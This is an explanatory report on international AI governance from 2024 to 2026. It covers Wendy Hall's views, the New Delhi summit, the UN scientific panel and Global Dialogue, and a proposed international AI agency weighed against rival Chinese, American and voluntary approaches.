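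Speed matters most when the aim is to control frontier models. Few countries have companies that can build them, so a testing agreement could work without most of the UN's members. But it could not work for long without the United States and China. Hassabis pointed out that any company can gain by breaking rules that its competitors keep, and the same is true of states. A small group of friendly countries could form quickly but would leave out at least one of the two. A small group makes much less sense for sharing benefits or agreeing standards that people everywhere will use, because the countries with the greatest need would have no say.

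### Paris and New Delhi

Even a few capable states may not agree. According to the Web Science Institute, Hall attended the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. In a footnote to her Royal Society talk, Hall wrote that "we were told" Britain had refused because the text did not mention safety and security. If that was the reason, the summits had changed a great deal in the 15 months since Bletchley, which Hall had criticized for paying too much attention to long-term danger.

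India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. The Bletchley summit had drawn 28 states (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026, *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*), while New Delhi drew delegates from more than a hundred countries (Krishnan, 2026, *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*). The organisers concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, a clear change from the earlier concern with hazards (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, 2026). Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called for AI to be democratised and to become a means of inclusion, especially in the Global South (PMIndia, 2026, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

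Hall gave a keynote there on 18 February. She warned that AI risked repeating the mistakes of the early web, and urged people to consider its unintended effects on society as well as its technical progress, according to University of Southampton Delhi's *Responsible AI in a Rapidly Changing World*. This short summary comes from her own university and doesn't quote her directly, but the theme is familiar from her work on web science. Hassabis's keynote was much more dramatic. He estimated that AGI could have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution and that the change could unfold within a decade, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis*.

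She spoke more bluntly in an interview two days later. "All the CEOs are men," she said, and called the situation at the summit "amazingly awful" because half the population was in effect missing from the conversation. *Alpha male AI world shuts out women*, the CTV News article that carried the interview, noted that Modi had posed for a photograph with 13 men and one woman from the technology industry. Hall argued that the imbalance also affects the products, because the people who build them don't think about gender bias. She thought things were getting worse in AI, though the many young Indian women at the summit had encouraged her.

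Some evidence suggests that holding the summit in India changed what people talked about. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who appeared before the MPs alongside Hall, had watched AI executives look uncomfortable as they were "forced to talk about Indian people, Indian farmers". Hall told the same committee how enthusiastic the young people there had been about using AI to help others in India.

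But by June she had decided that "nothing came out of India", although she put attendance at 250,000. The Indian government, by contrast, had announced in *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) that its vision of responsible AI had won "strong global endorsement". Both may be true, since countries can endorse a vision without agreeing to act on it. The summit had given Hall much of what she had asked for after Bletchley, including a host from the Global South and more attention to AI's benefits, but she still wanted something more binding. Hassabis thought the summits had been useful for bringing countries together, but he agreed with her that "talking shops are not going to be enough".

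## What became of the recommendations, and why does Hall now want an international AI agency?

UN member states have created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, two of the seven things the advisory body recommended. They have weakened, redirected or postponed the other five. Hall supports both new institutions, but in July 2026 she called for a standing international agency for AI, which the UN report had declined to propose.

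### The Global Digital Compact

Governments came closest to officially answering the UN report with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration.

In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states firmly committed to the panel and the dialogue but left the details of both to later negotiation. They did not endorse the report as a whole. The chapter on AI mentions the advisory body once, where states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and computing in poorer countries, taking into account the body's idea of a global fund.

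| Recommendation | What followed | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 | Adopted, with fewer publications |
| Policy dialogue | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 | Adopted, but meets once a year instead of twice |
| Standards exchange | States called on standards bodies to work together | Left to the standards bodies |
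| Capacity development network | More than 20 countries nominated centres | Partly begun |
| Global fund | The Secretary-General reported on ways to pay for it | No fund yet |
| Global data framework | States asked for a working group on data governance | Changed, with less focus on AI |
| AI office | The UN has an office for digital technology in general | Changed, with a wider remit |

The advisory body had wanted a small office for AI alone. States asked for one that would build on the existing technology envoy's office and coordinate the UN's digital work, and this is now the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. States similarly broadened the proposed data framework. The compact gives data governance to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which should report by the Assembly's 81st session, ending in September 2027. The group may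 still produce common principles for sharing data across borders, but it covers data and development as a whole, and the data that companies use to train AI is only part of that.

Of the recommendations, the fund has generated the most documents, but it has raised no money. Guterres's report on financing, dated 2 July 2025, looked at how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists this item as "Completed", but only the report is complete. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). The advisory body had estimated $350 million to $1 billion a year. In July, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN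 chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. His term ends this month, so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

### What the panel and the dialogue may do

Spain and Costa Rica led another eleven months of negotiations on the two firm commitments. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish thematic briefs, which could partly replace the special reports on new dangers that the advisory body wanted, but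 the terms omit the quarterly digests it proposed.

The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments meet there with companies, researchers and civil society, and the two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Its topics include safe systems, human rights and open models, but not the voluntary reporting of serious AI incidents, which the advisory body had suggested.

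Neither institution may deal with military AI. Both depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. States can reconsider the two institutions when they review the compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

The consensus of 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States insisted on a recorded vote on Guterres's 40 candidates for the panel. He had chosen them from more than 2,600, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 states cast no vote. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach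 of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A large majority of the states that voted were therefore willing to proceed without the United States, at least on a body that could not bind them.

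### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. According to the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The UN plans a first comprehensive report for 2027.

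Some of the findings bear on who could govern AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

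The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But at the launch, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance above 3,000, including more than 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level and sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. In them, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments therefore seem more interested in having the UN help them use AI than in having it restrain frontier AI companies.

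The meeting produced no binding agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found: AI has both promise and risks, the divides between countries persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute any of these. The four areas do not include the common baselines for frontier systems, or the common methods to verify them, that Guterres had called for. A speaker recalled his call on the second day, according to a United Nations transcript.

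Another proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", would have the UN connect existing initiatives and help like-minded countries work together without creating a regulator. The next session may go further. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly's terms did not require this of their predecessors.

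There seems to be no record of Hall attending the Geneva meeting. She chairs the ambassadors of the research programme RAi UK, whose July newsletter, *RAi Connect* (2026), has an item headed "At the Heart of Global AI Governance in Geneva". The item mentions a letter that she and Simon Chesterman wrote to the Financial Times, but it doesn't place her at the meeting.

### Two claims from her 2025 talk

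Hall told her Royal Society audience in January 2025 that the UN report "was largely accepted by the UN General Assembly" in the month of its release. That is a generous description, because the Assembly adopted its own text. Most of the report's seven proposals have some echo in the compact, and two went through almost intact, but on several of the others the Assembly asked for studies and proposals. A listener could easily have thought that governments had agreed to a fund, which they had not.

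Her other claim was less accurate. She said that carrying out the report would create a panel of scientists to set "unified standards and policies" for AI, and she compared this to past nuclear treaties. In fact, the panel summarises research, may not prescribe policy and is not backed by a treaty. Hall spoke seven months before the Assembly settled the mandate, so she could not have known its exact wording. But the advisory body had already modelled the panel on the climate panel and turned down a body with nuclear-style powers, and the compact had described the panel's work as assessing impacts, risks and opportunities. Hall may have been combining several recommendations, since the report also proposed a standards exchange. She did make clear that the panel depended on what governments did next.

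The body Hall described would have been much stronger than the one that exists. Eighteen months later, she asked for an institution that would do part of the stronger body's job.

### The agency that Hall and Chesterman propose

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, was also involved in the UN advisory body. He and Hall published their case in the Straits Times on 6 July 2026, the day the Geneva meeting opened. Four days earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI in the Financial Times. It was built around an American-led forum of governments and independent experts. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) thought this better than leaving every country to improvise, but noted that Altman had not mentioned the UN.

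They see four problems with the present arrangements. AI advances faster than governments can pass laws, regulators can hire staff or courts can decide who is responsible. Rules are fragmented because the main powers are moving in different directions while companies and models cross borders, and most other states will adopt rules they did not help write. Accountability is weak because many leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. Without deliberate effort, AI will also widen existing gaps in computing power, data, talent and bargaining power.

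Their answer is an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. Existing groups, such as the international network of government AI institutes, would supply much of the method. The agency would not be a world government for AI, "nor would it license every model". (That wording leaves open whether it might license some.)

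Chesterman and Hall think waiting for a universal treaty would mean paralysis. They say a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" could begin the work and gain legitimacy as it grew. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as likely to act. In their view, the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but neither should be able to delay the start. They see the main conflict as one between public authority and private companies, more than between East and West.

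This is a clear change from 2024, when the advisory body left an agency for later, in case dangers such as uncontrollable systems appeared. Chesterman and Hall do not argue that any of these dangers has arrived. They point to AI agents, new hacking abilities, disruption in the labour market and the widening gap between countries, and conclude that the risks are "no longer speculative". In effect, they have dropped the idea of waiting for such dangers to appear before creating an agency. This seems more sensible, given how long states take to set up an institution.

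But the agency they want is much weaker than the one the advisory body rejected, which could have verified compliance and enforced rules. Several of the proposed agency's tasks overlap with work that the panel, the dialogue and the capacity network already do or are meant to do. Its new work would be practical work on testing and a permanent channel for incidents and sensitive information, neither of which a yearly report and a two-day meeting can provide.

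The agency's proposed tasks fit the argument for it least well on accountability. Chesterman and Hall write that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority", yet none of the tasks they list would let the agency compel a company to submit a model, disclose an accident or delay a release. Member states could supply that authority through their own laws, using the agency's tests as the standard. The article doesn't discuss this option or who would pay for the agency.

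### The case against it

Ryan Nabil, a technology policy analyst in Washington, argued against a single AI agency when the advisory body was new. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, he wrote that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development raise different problems, and that each needs its own kind of institution. He also doubted the comparison with nuclear power, partly for the reasons the advisory body later gave. He added that governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. He preferred voluntary frameworks and AI projects inside existing UN agencies.

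Chesterman and Hall answer part of this objection by giving up inspection and general licensing. They propose a narrower agency than the one Nabil had in mind, and its tasks even include the sort of help for national regulators that he favoured. But their aims are still very broad. An agency that has to prevent catastrophes, share out the benefits of AI and train regulators could easily spend its first years arguing over priorities, particularly since governments ranked those priorities differently from everyone else before Geneva. The agency would be easier to defend if it began with testing and incident reports.

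A harder problem is that the coalition would not include the countries that make most frontier AI. Without the United States and China, its members could hold at most about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted. Chatham House similarly thinks the Dialogue of Dialogues "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China". It still favours smaller coalitions for technical work, such as agreeing on terms, risk categories and incident report formats, and considers Britain well placed to rally the middle powers.

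Chesterman and Hall reply only that momentum among the middle powers would lead to a durable institution. They could have added that American companies want to sell in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf, so a common test across those markets would be costly to ignore. How far this would work is uncertain. The EU is a large market, but according to the legal scholar Jianyun Huang in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), its AI Act has not yet changed practice abroad the way its data protection law did.

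The coalition is also hard to reconcile with Chesterman and Hall's praise for the UN, where every country has a seat. Their list of likely founders includes no African or Latin American state. They promise that legitimacy will come over time, but the first standards would already be written when later members joined, which is what Chesterman and Hall object to now.

Some critics doubt that governments will act before something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chesterman and Hall almost concede this. They describe public worry about AI as a resource that could fade before anyone uses it, and say that if the world waits for a crisis, "we will already have failed". That is a good reason to want an agency early, but it doesn't show that governments will agree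 to one. Even if the sceptics are right, expanding a small agency already running tests would be quicker in an emergency than negotiating a new one.

### Rival routes

China has gone furthest towards a new organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. No Western countries and few African ones joined. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a closed discussion in July saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. Huang, who works at a Chinese university, wants the organisation to become a treaty body that sets binding safety standards and monitors compliance. He would start with a general convention and add protocols as states came to agree. This is slower than Hall and Chesterman's approach but would give the organisation legal powers that theirs lacks.

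The United States prefers voluntary arrangements at home and partnerships that it leads abroad. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The US-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for chips and AI has 24 signatories, including Britain and Germany, two of the states that Hall and Chesterman hope will lead their coalition. Many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, so they may hesitate to join an agency that Washington dislikes.

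The two powers have also begun to talk to each other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents in September 2026. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. These talks could reach the developers that a coalition of middle powers cannot, and they cover the military uses that the UN panel and dialogue must exclude, but no other country takes part in them.

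On 4 December 2026, at Buckingham Palace, King Charles launched ten principles for AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped develop. Under the principles, AI should be safe and honest by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and people should stay responsible for the gravest decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Hall would probably agree with most of them, but she and Chesterman consider voluntary commitments of this kind insufficient by themselves. The University of Southampton has said that she was asked to advise the King on AI, but the newspaper's report does not mention her, and there is no published evidence that she worked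 on the principles.
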